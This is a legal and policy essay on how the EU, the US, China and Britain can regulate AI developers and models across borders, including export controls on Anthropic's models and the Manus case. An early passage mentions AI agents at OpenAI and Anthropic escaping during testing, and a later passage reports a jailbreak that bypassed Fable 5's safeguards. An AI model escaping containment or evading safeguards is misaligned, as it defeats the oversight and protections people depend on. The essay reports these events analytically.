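However, the act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union". If Pellam had engineers in Paris who worked with the new model, the Commission could argue that the act applied. Pellam could avoid the argument without moving anyone by changing its network permissions so that only its staff in B could use the model.

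Testing is also largely exempt. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents affected the real world, but this exception fits their escapes poorly because the act's definition describes a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and neither company had planned one.

The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The lawyers Constantin cites think the research exemption covers testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, and described the act as "product legislation" built around the moment a product goes on the market.

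Both sides have some support in the text. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, which would make little sense if development were always exempt. The provisions can be reconciled if the duties cover a model's whole history once its developer brings it to the EU market. On that reading, the Commission has a good case if the agents ran on models already on sale in the EU, and a poor one if they ran on models that never were. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

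Even a clear legal power to order a recall would not help much with an unreleased model, because there is nothing to recall. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer facing a restriction can also say it has shut down one model and is using another.

The EU still has some leverage, because a developer with secret models usually has other models on sale. Parliament and the member states could pass a law that makes access to the EU market conditional on information about everything a developer runs internally. If Pellam refused, it would risk its €1 billion of yearly profit. However, a developer that hid a model would be hard to detect, and the United States might object to the EU demanding secrets about models that no European can buy.

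For now, the EU sometimes depends on developers' goodwill. In 2026 Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model it had released only to selected organizations, according to Agence Europe.

A government can more easily regulate work that happens on its own territory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Several of the leading developers are based in California, so the state can require this without relying on their sales there. It would lose much of that advantage if they moved.

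### Models that anyone can download

The EU AI Act also covers open-weight models. It exempts their developers from some documentation requirements and from appointing a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Enforcement is difficult after a model's release. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, the developer cannot withdraw them, even if the Commission orders it to. The Commission could ask Hugging Face to take the files down, but copies would remain on private computers and on sites elsewhere. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) warns that open-weight models are approaching the abilities of closed ones, and that Europe depends on American and Chinese developers over whom it has very little influence.

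DeepSeek had published the weights of the model behind its chatbot, so Italians who lost access to the app could use the same model through another company or, with enough chips, run it themselves. This resolved the regulator's original complaint, since their data no longer had to go to China. Running the model elsewhere would not have resolved a concern that it could help someone build a weapon.

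A government can still regulate the companies on its territory that offer an open-weight model as a service. Large models need expensive hardware, so most people use them through such companies. As smaller models improve, more people will be able to run capable ones at home, where regulators are unlikely to notice.

Some developers try to exclude Europeans through their license terms. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a license that gave people living in the EU and companies based there no right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The license still allowed Europeans to use products that others had built on those models.

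Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the developer's duties under the AI Act. A small software company in Toronto could then have to give the Commission a risk assessment for a model that Meta trained in the United States, without having the training records needed to write one.

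## How far do US export controls follow a company's models and staff abroad?

Country D can set conditions for the models Pellam brings into its market. Export controls let a government decide who may receive products from its own country. In June 2026 the United States used such controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic then switched both off for everyone.

### How a control attaches to a product

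Most US controls on commercial technology are in the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will use it for. A company can ship an advanced AI chip to Japan without a license, for example, but needs one to ship the same chip to China.

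US export controls still apply after delivery. The Japanese buyer makes a reexport if it sends the chip on to China, or an in-country transfer if it passes the chip to another user in Japan. Either can require US permission even when no American takes part, because BIS claims authority over US-origin items wherever they are. It also claims authority over foreign products that contain enough controlled American content, and over some made with American technology.

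A product's origin is an unusual basis for rule-making power, and Kamminga does not list it among the grounds for such power. In the 1982 dispute over equipment for the Soviet Union, the European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality. The United States gave way but continued to claim rule-making power based on origin. Foreign companies mostly comply because they want to keep buying American products.

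How the regulations apply also depends on people's nationality. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a French engineer on a work visa reads controlled design files in San Francisco, her employer has exported them to France under this rule. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. A similar rule applies abroad, so an American company's London office may need a license to show the files to an Indian colleague.

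Some controls apply to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they work. In October 2022, BIS restricted what they could do to support advanced chip factories in China, and some of them stopped working for Chinese customers and employers. An American researcher who joins a foreign AI company can therefore remain under US rules for certain kinds of work, such as helping a foreign military intelligence service.

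US export controls generally do not cover published technology and software, so they mostly stop applying to a model once its developer lets anyone download the weights.

Until 2026 BIS regulated AI almost entirely through export controls on chips. The AI Diffusion Rule also added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list, but the Trump administration did not enforce the rule and repealed it in late 2026, as Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

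BIS can also control something not on its list by sending a company an "is informed" letter. In the letter, BIS privately notifies the company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as fairly routine for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, where they usually concern specific customers.

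### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against this use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations to defend their own systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused.

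At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a license to export, reexport or transfer two of its models to any foreign person, whether abroad or in the United States. That included Anthropic's foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm whose client later sued over the order, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

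Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models worldwide but kept its older models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey the order but thought it was probably a misunderstanding, and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

After two weeks of negotiation, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could name everyone who would get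 it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, for deemed exports as well as ordinary ones. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Mythos 5 was still restricted in practice. Anthropic had restored access only for approved US organizations and was "coordinating" with the government on access for the rest, including foreign partners. By then no license was required, so the restriction came from informal influence rather than a legal control.

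The withdrawal was also conditional on Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for restoring it and offers no hearing or appeal.

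### Is using a model an export?

One of the two legal grounds Commerce cited in the June 12 letter is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the section requires and, if not, what allowed it to skip them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

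The other ground is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item may reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreign persons worldwide. It is hard to see how a rule about hostile intelligence services justifies denying an office worker in Canada access to the models.

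Even if Commerce had the power to control the models, it also had to treat a customer's use of them as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might be controlling: the weights, dangerous answers and access to the running model.

A model's weights are the easiest case, because sending someone a copy clearly transfers technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, which stay on servers while questions and answers travel over the internet. A control on weights alone would mostly affect foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

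The regulations define technology partly as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Commerce named the models rather than particular answers in its letter, and did not say which controlled items they would help anyone build.

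To bar ordinary foreign users, the order also had to cover access to Fable 5. The Harvard essay calls this a "considerable stretch". BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release of it, and someone typing questions into Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its code.

Commerce could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay replies that BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of an ordinary program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation may be a much more practical way to copy what a program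 does.

BIS's earlier opinions are a bigger difficulty. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and companies had widely relied on them.

Congress also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The bill would let Commerce control a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network if that use posed a serious national security risk. The bill would hardly be needed if existing law already allowed this, but courts are cautious about such arguments because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove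 doubt.

On June 23, one customer, an American company called Legion LegalTech with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and no judge ruled on the argument.

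A court might have ruled against the Commerce Department on remote access. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department from most of the usual rules for challenging agencies in court, and willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. A developer with its headquarters and executives in San Francisco therefore has good reason to comply before challenging the department, even if it expects to win.

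### Was the order justified?

The case for the order starts with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable 5's safeguards failed, anyone with an account might have gained some of that ability. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

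Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two ways to decide when a model is too dangerous to export. A government can ask whether the model adds to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, regardless of what other models are available. The first test avoids burdening American companies for no benefit. However, officials need detailed knowledge of other models to apply it, and by the time they are sure, the ability may have spread too widely to be recalled. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second test too easily.

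The order looks weak on the narrower test. Anthropic tried the technique from Amazon's report on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. These results show that this jailbreak gave attackers little, but they don't rule out a worse one. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. There was also a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer notes that the report had a single source and that Anthropic said the government never raised the matter.

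The secrecy is harder to defend. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and they learned about the order from Anthropic, not from the government. The legal grounds became public only when Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Foreign customers could not apply for an exemption or find out what would end the ban. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a process set out in law.

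Many observers also suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. At first there were reportedly no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. The government had asked OpenAI to do this but had not issued it an export order. So officials worried about more than one developer, although they treated Anthropic more harshly.

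US allies lost access to Mythos along with everyone else. The EU lost it days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain reportedly asked for an exemption. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, predicts that the episode will strengthen European demands for AI that Washington cannot switch off.

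Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that such controls drive customers to Chinese models. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model that it advertised as available without borders. The timing is better evidence of good marketing than of lost trust, because Z.ai must have trained the model before the order. Chinese open models had also been gaining users since late 2024, well before the order. Still, a foreign company that built its product on Fable 5 now knows that it can lose access to the model in an evening.

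Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect of a ban on foreign nationals when they claim that it locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models. They reason that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Even a much smaller share of staff could still include people a laboratory cannot easily replace.

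### Moving abroad with an American model

Suppose country C, where Pellam trains its models, is the United States. The models Pellam has already trained are still of US origin if it changes its legal seat or moves its executives abroad. Copying the weights to a data center in Norway is an export. If engineers in its London office work with those weights, Pellam may be exporting them to Britain and, legally, to the engineers' home countries as well.

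Pellam can do most of this without a license as long as BIS has not controlled the model. BIS can impose controls by letter, and Pellam would then need permission to send on a copy that is already abroad or to give new people access to it. The US claim over customers abroad is much weaker in law, for the reasons the Harvard essay gives, but in June 2026 it was enough to cut them off.

Pellam would have to train a new model outside the United States to escape these controls. Even then, if the new model started from the old weights or depended heavily on controlled technology from the American laboratory, BIS could argue that it was still partly American. A foreign product can generally contain up to 25% controlled American content by value before the regulations apply, but there is no agreed way to measure what share of a model is American. The regulations also have no clear test for a model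 that engineers in California train remotely on a cluster in Norway.

The controls also restrict American staff. A laboratory abroad could not use them for work that BIS forbids US citizens to do anywhere, though those rules cover only certain military, intelligence and weapons uses and some chipmaking.

Pellam would probably still need American chips. On November 19, 2026, a BIS rule took effect that is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule controls what the data center uses its chips for, which avoids the dispute over whether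 remote access is an export. It therefore affects a foreign data center even if the tenant uses no American model.

The same rule gives American developers a reason not to move their headquarters. It added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted qualifying buyers and users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. A developer that moved its parent company's headquarters to Europe could lose that exemption and need a license for the chips in its next Malaysian data center.

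US export controls could become looser or tighter. A court could hold that using a model over the internet is not an export, which would free most foreign customers from the controls but leave those on weights in place. If the Senate passes the Remote Access Security Act and the president signs it, Commerce would have a much firmer legal basis for another order like the one in June. Commerce could also extend its rules to models that foreigners train abroad on American chips, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done in some cases.

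Austria has invited Anthropic to move there. If the company accepted, Fable 5 would still be a US-origin model in Vienna. A later model trained from scratch in Europe might not be, but BIS could still refuse licenses for the chips needed to train it.

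## Can a government stop an AI company from leaving?

Export controls can still apply to a model abroad, but a government may prefer to keep the whole company at home. China came close to doing this in 2026, when it made Meta give up Manus, a start-up that had moved to Singapore the year before. No frontier developer is known to have tried to leave the United States, so whether the US government could stop one depends on the president's legal powers.

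### How Manus left China

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the web, analyze data and write reports with little supervision. Its founder, Xiao Hong, had run software businesses in Wuhan since about 2015. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology built the first version of Manus. Xiao still held 28% of that company in early 2025. The business had also had a Singapore company since about 2023, well before it moved its headquarters there.

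Manus launched in March 2025, and within weeks the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it. US rules restrict American investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury reportedly looked into the deal (Gordon, 2026, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*).

That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and laid off other employees in China. It reportedly also deleted its Chinese social media accounts and blocked Chinese visitors from its website. *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Withers, describes these steps. Chinese companies make such moves often enough that the practice has a name, "Singapore-washing". Gordon suggests that Manus may have wanted to satisfy American regulators and get easier access to Nvidia's chips. If so, it moved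 more to avoid American rules on Chinese companies than to avoid Chinese rules on AI.

By December Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million. On December 29 it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed a price, but Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) put it at around $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that it would close what was left of Manus's business in China.

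### The order to cancel the sale

On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment. In March, the Financial Times reported that China had barred the two co-founders from leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported only that officials had interviewed two executives and advised them to stay for the time being. Few people would defy such advice, even without a formal ban. The ministry said it knew nothing about the matter.

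The decision came on April 27 from the office that reviews foreign investment for national security at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. In a single sentence, the office prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and told the parties to cancel it. It gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal. According to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the law firm O'Melveny, China had never used its 2021 review rules to undo a completed deal.

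Meta began unwinding its purchase of Manus, and from the beginning of June it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Meta had said the purchase complied fully with the law. It had been unclear how anyone could reverse the deal, because Manus's employees had already joined Meta's AI team and investors such as Tencent had already been paid.

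On August 11 Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had created since the sale, and gave them until August 23 to save copies (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). On August 12, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other former shareholders were buying the company back from Meta. By early September, Manus's original founders were running it independently again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

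The founders still had a valuable company after Meta's exit. In October, Manus's parent raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The investment reportedly valued the company at $4 billion (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026), about twice what Meta had paid. Meta could return the shares and delete the data, but its engineers would still know what they had learned about the product.

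### The hooks that Beijing still had

Beijing never publicly explained why it had authority over an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, but Chambers offers a plausible reconstruction of its reasoning. Chinese law defines foreign investment as investing in China "directly or indirectly", and the review rules cover foreigners who gain control of Chinese businesses in key technologies. By calling the target a "project", the office could treat the research in Beijing, the transfer of staff and the sale in Singapore as parts of one Chinese undertaking that a foreigner was about to control.

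This theory's weakness is that it has no obvious limit. Manus had left China only months before the sale, but the same reasoning could apply to a company whose founders left ten years earlier. Chambers concedes that companies cannot know in advance how much of a connection is enough.

Lawyers also disagree about which other Chinese laws mattered. Withers lists technology export controls and data rules among the "red lines" behind the decision, and thinks Manus's reasoning engine was probably a restricted technology. Chambers is more careful, noting that the authorities are only known to have applied the security review rules. According to O'Melveny, they chose those rules for practical reasons, since export and data rules would not have let them undo a change of ownership, and a competition review would have taken longer and required published reasons.

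Beijing's legal theory was effective largely because Beijing had leverage over the people and companies involved. The founders were in China during the review, which gave Beijing the kind of leverage France had over Telegram while Pavel Durov was in the country. Tencent, which had sold its shares to Meta and later helped buy the company back, is Chinese. Meta could have lost revenue, because advertisers based in China supplied about 11% of its total in 2024, although its social networks are blocked there. There is no public evidence that Beijing threatened that revenue, and it may not have needed to. China did not need help from a Singapore court because Meta and the founders complied.

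Governments often use investment screening, the review of foreign purchases for security risks, to reopen old deals. In 2020 the United States ordered ByteDance, a Chinese company, to sell TikTok's American business, based on ByteDance's 2017 purchase of an American app. Washington had more obvious grounds to intervene than Beijing, since the purchased app was an American business with American users. It also gave more detailed reasons, and when a later law forced a sale, TikTok was able to challenge it in the Supreme Court, where it lost.

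Manus had already left China when a Chinese government order canceled its sale to an American buyer. The order did not require the company to bring its headquarters or engineers back.

### New rules on moving abroad

Before the Manus case, Beijing had tolerated Singapore-washing. Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute on China, told AFP that the order was a signal "to its own tech leaders, more than to anybody else" (Energy Daily).

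On June 1 China published a regulation on outbound investment, which took effect a month later. Work on it began before the dispute over Manus, though the dispute may have influenced the final text. *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, an unofficial translation and commentary by Geopolitechs, shows that the regulation was already on the government's legislative agenda for 2025. *The Chinese State Goes Abroad* (Kam 2026) says the cabinet adopted it about three months before it took effect, which would put its adoption before the April order.

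The regulation fills two gaps that the Manus case exposed. It creates a security review for investments that Chinese companies and residents make abroad and for later sales of those investments. If a Chinese company sets up a Singapore subsidiary and sells it to an American buyer, Beijing can now review the sale as a disposal of a Chinese investment, without having to describe it as foreign investment in China.

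The other gap concerned technology transferred through people. Chinese investors need permission to transfer restricted technology abroad, and under the regulation, sending engineers overseas, training people there or giving technical guidance across the border can count as a transfer. A start-up that moves its core team to Singapore could therefore break the rules even if nobody takes any files.

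Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists fines of up to 1% of an investment's value for investors who refuse to give up a prohibited investment, and personal fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for the managers responsible. Investors who endanger national security can lose the right to invest abroad for one to three years. The power to make investors sell is a far greater threat than the 1% fine, which would be only about $20 million on a deal the size of Manus's.

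In October the NDRC published detailed measures that took effect on December 1. According to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026), the measures count individual residents as well as companies as investors, and tighten reporting requirements for large overseas reinvestments.

Beijing can also use its control of stock market listings to influence where companies register. Many Chinese technology companies have a parent in the Cayman Islands and need clearance from China's securities regulator to list in Hong Kong. Withers reports that only one company with such a structure got clearance in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 over a similar period in 2025. Moonshot AI and StepFun, two Chinese model developers, are among the companies weighing whether to move their registration back to China, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese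 AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*. Founders who need a listing to get rich have a strong reason to make that move even if the government doesn't order it.

These rules may lead some founders to leave China earlier. The June regulation covers investors within China, so a Chinese engineer who already lives in California and starts a company there with American money seems not to be covered. Gordon expects more founders to set up abroad from the start. If they do, China would lose companies before they were valuable enough for its regulators to notice.

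### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay published by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, Anders Woodruff argues that a company probably could not escape the US government's leverage completely. A company might try this because of political pressure or strict safety laws. It would have to move its chips, money, staff and intellectual property, above all its model weights. If it kept renting American computers, the government could still cut it off.

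The government could require an export license for the company's chips, even if the company was only shipping them to itself, and then refuse to grant one. Woodruff thinks smuggling would not work at this scale, because smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer would need millions. Smuggled chips make up a large share of China's compute, but they went to many buyers over several years, and a famous company could not empty its data centers without anyone noticing.

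The developer could abandon its old chips and buy new ones abroad. Woodruff expects the government to block this too, by threatening to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software.

To cut off a relocating company's money, Woodruff turns to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A relocating company would have to deal with foreign landlords, banks and suppliers, and the president could block those transactions. The company could also lose its American banks and investors, and any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to refuse it as a customer. It might then struggle to pay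 salaries.

The president's power to stop a company from leaving under IEEPA is less certain than Woodruff suggests. The president would have to explain why an American company's decision to leave is a threat from abroad, although courts rarely question such declarations. The law also exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody has tested in court whether the exemption covers model weights. In early 2026 Trump lost a case over tariffs he had imposed under the same law, but Woodruff distinguishes tariffs, which are taxes, from the outright bans he has in mind.

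He writes that moving the weights would be illegal and would give the government grounds to arrest the company's leaders. One reader objected that model weights were not under export control, which was largely right at the time. But the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June 2026, and it could probably do the same to a company it suspected of leaving. The move would be hard to keep secret afterward, since a very capable model that appeared abroad without a long training run would raise suspicion.

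Woodruff accepts that staff could leave with their own money, but he thinks what they remember would not be enough to compete with their former laboratories.

He is also confident that the government would use these powers. He compares an AI company announcing its departure to the defense company Lockheed Martin saying it was moving to Canada. The Trump administration has called AI dominance a national security imperative, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much compute American companies could move abroad. Blocking a departure would also be legally easier than nationalizing a company, which would require action by Congress.

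He does not discuss investment screening, which would be poorly suited to stopping a company from leaving. It normally applies when a foreigner gains control of a business, and an American developer could move abroad while keeping the same American owners.

### Objections to Woodruff

Several readers of the essay were not convinced. One asked why a government that was letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and American companies build data centers in the Middle East, would be willing to stop a company from moving. Woodruff called this a fair point but weak evidence against his argument. Chip exports earn profits for American companies and make other countries depend on American technology, whereas a departing developer would offer neither benefit. The government can also stop chip sales later, but it would have trouble making a company come back.

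Frontier developers often rent their data centers, so one could move to Europe and keep using American computers. This would be the easiest way to leave, but it would not achieve what Woodruff's imagined company wants, because the US government could order the cloud providers to close the company's account.

Time may be a bigger problem for Woodruff's argument. A reader observed that over two years or more, the location of today's chips matters less than where companies install the next ones. Woodruff expects a backlash against gradual departures too, but Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding in London without one. A developer could move a little more of its work abroad each year without announcing that it was leaving, and officials would find it difficult to say when the expansion had gone too far.

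One skeptic thought an AI company would have nowhere to go, since every country rich enough to host a frontier developer is in the American, Chinese or European sphere of influence. Canada was suggested, but the United States could put enormous economic pressure on it, so even an allied government that welcomed the company might not be able to protect it.

### Why a laboratory might not want to go

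Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. When he wrote his essay on poaching a frontier laboratory, some Europeans hoped Anthropic might move to Europe. Leicht thinks they were treating Anthropic as a group of engineers who could be persuaded to prefer Paris to San Francisco. He describes frontier developers as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute".

Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online through a single American project, as well as capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data center deal. Europe's entire stock of public AI compute, under EuroHPC, was roughly 57,000 chips. Anthropic's one project therefore involved about 17 times as many chips, though this comparison ignores differences in chip speed. It also leaves out Europe's private data centers, but many of those belong to American companies.

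Europe's planned computing projects would come too late. The most ambitious, a one-gigawatt French supercomputer, had only a preliminary agreement, and Leicht expected the EU's "AI gigafactories" to start operating in 2028 at the earliest. He also doubted that Anthropic could keep its American compute after a public departure, because Washington could restrict both exports of the chips and remote access to them.

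Capital was the other obstacle. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to do so before OpenAI. If it moved, it would have to reassure investors again and might end up listed on a European stock exchange, with much less money available. One of Woodruff's readers, citing Crunchbase, put venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. Creating a capital market would take a government longer than matching an American tax rate, which it might do within a year or two.

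Leicht advised European governments not to make a public offer. He argued that the US government knew Anthropic could not really leave, so an offer would give the company no bargaining power. It would also let the administration portray Anthropic as disloyal and force the company to reject the idea publicly. He preferred a gradual approach in which allied countries would host more of the work of several American developers.

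### Austria's proposal

Less than four months later, on June 28, 2026, Austria made a public offer anyway, while the US restrictions on Anthropic's models were still in force. Its government released a letter from Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalization, to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. Pröll proposed that they "jointly explore the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

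The list did not include compute, which Leicht considered the main obstacle. Anthropic could already sell in the EU without moving there, so market access also gave it little reason to move. Pröll did not explain how the move would work and admitted that people would doubt it was possible. He argued that Europeans had to decide whether to shape their technological future or merely administer decisions that others had made. Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, called the request unusual.

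Anthropic did not immediately comment. That was probably its safest response, because it was negotiating with the Commerce Department and had nothing to gain from insulting either side. Two days after the letter, the department lifted the restrictions, which removed the most urgent reason for Austria's offer. There is no sign that the offer affected the department's decision.

"Participation" might mean something smaller than a new headquarters, such as a European investment in Anthropic or a larger European subsidiary. This would be more realistic, but it would not have protected European customers in June, when the order applied to the models themselves.

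### What could Britain do?

Britain differs from China and the United States because its best-known AI laboratory already belongs to a foreign company. The British government's main tool is the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers review deals that give someone control of a company or an asset. If a deal endangers national security, they can impose conditions, block it or undo it.

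The act defines assets broadly, including "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, such as software, algorithms and databases. Model weights would almost certainly qualify. Buyers have to notify the government before acquiring certain companies in sensitive fields, including AI. They do not have to report purchases of assets, but ministers can generally review a deal they were not told about up to five years afterwards. A company that breaks an order can be fined 5% of its worldwide turnover, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to five years.

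Ministers have used the power over assets even when the owner was neither being bought nor moving abroad. In July 2022, in the first deal they blocked under the act, they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

The act would be much harder to use against Google. Ministers cannot use it to undo Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because it does not cover deals that old. If Google transferred the rights to a model from its British company to its American one, ministers could in principle review the transfer, since the act covers deals within a corporate group. But the American company may already own those rights or be free to use the model, leaving little to review. The government would also have to argue that control by an American parent endangered Britain's security, even though that parent had controlled DeepMind for more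 than a decade.

The act could not have stopped Google from shifting AI leadership to California in 2026. Giving Koray Kavukcuoglu the final say over Gemini was not an acquisition, so ministers had no transaction to review.

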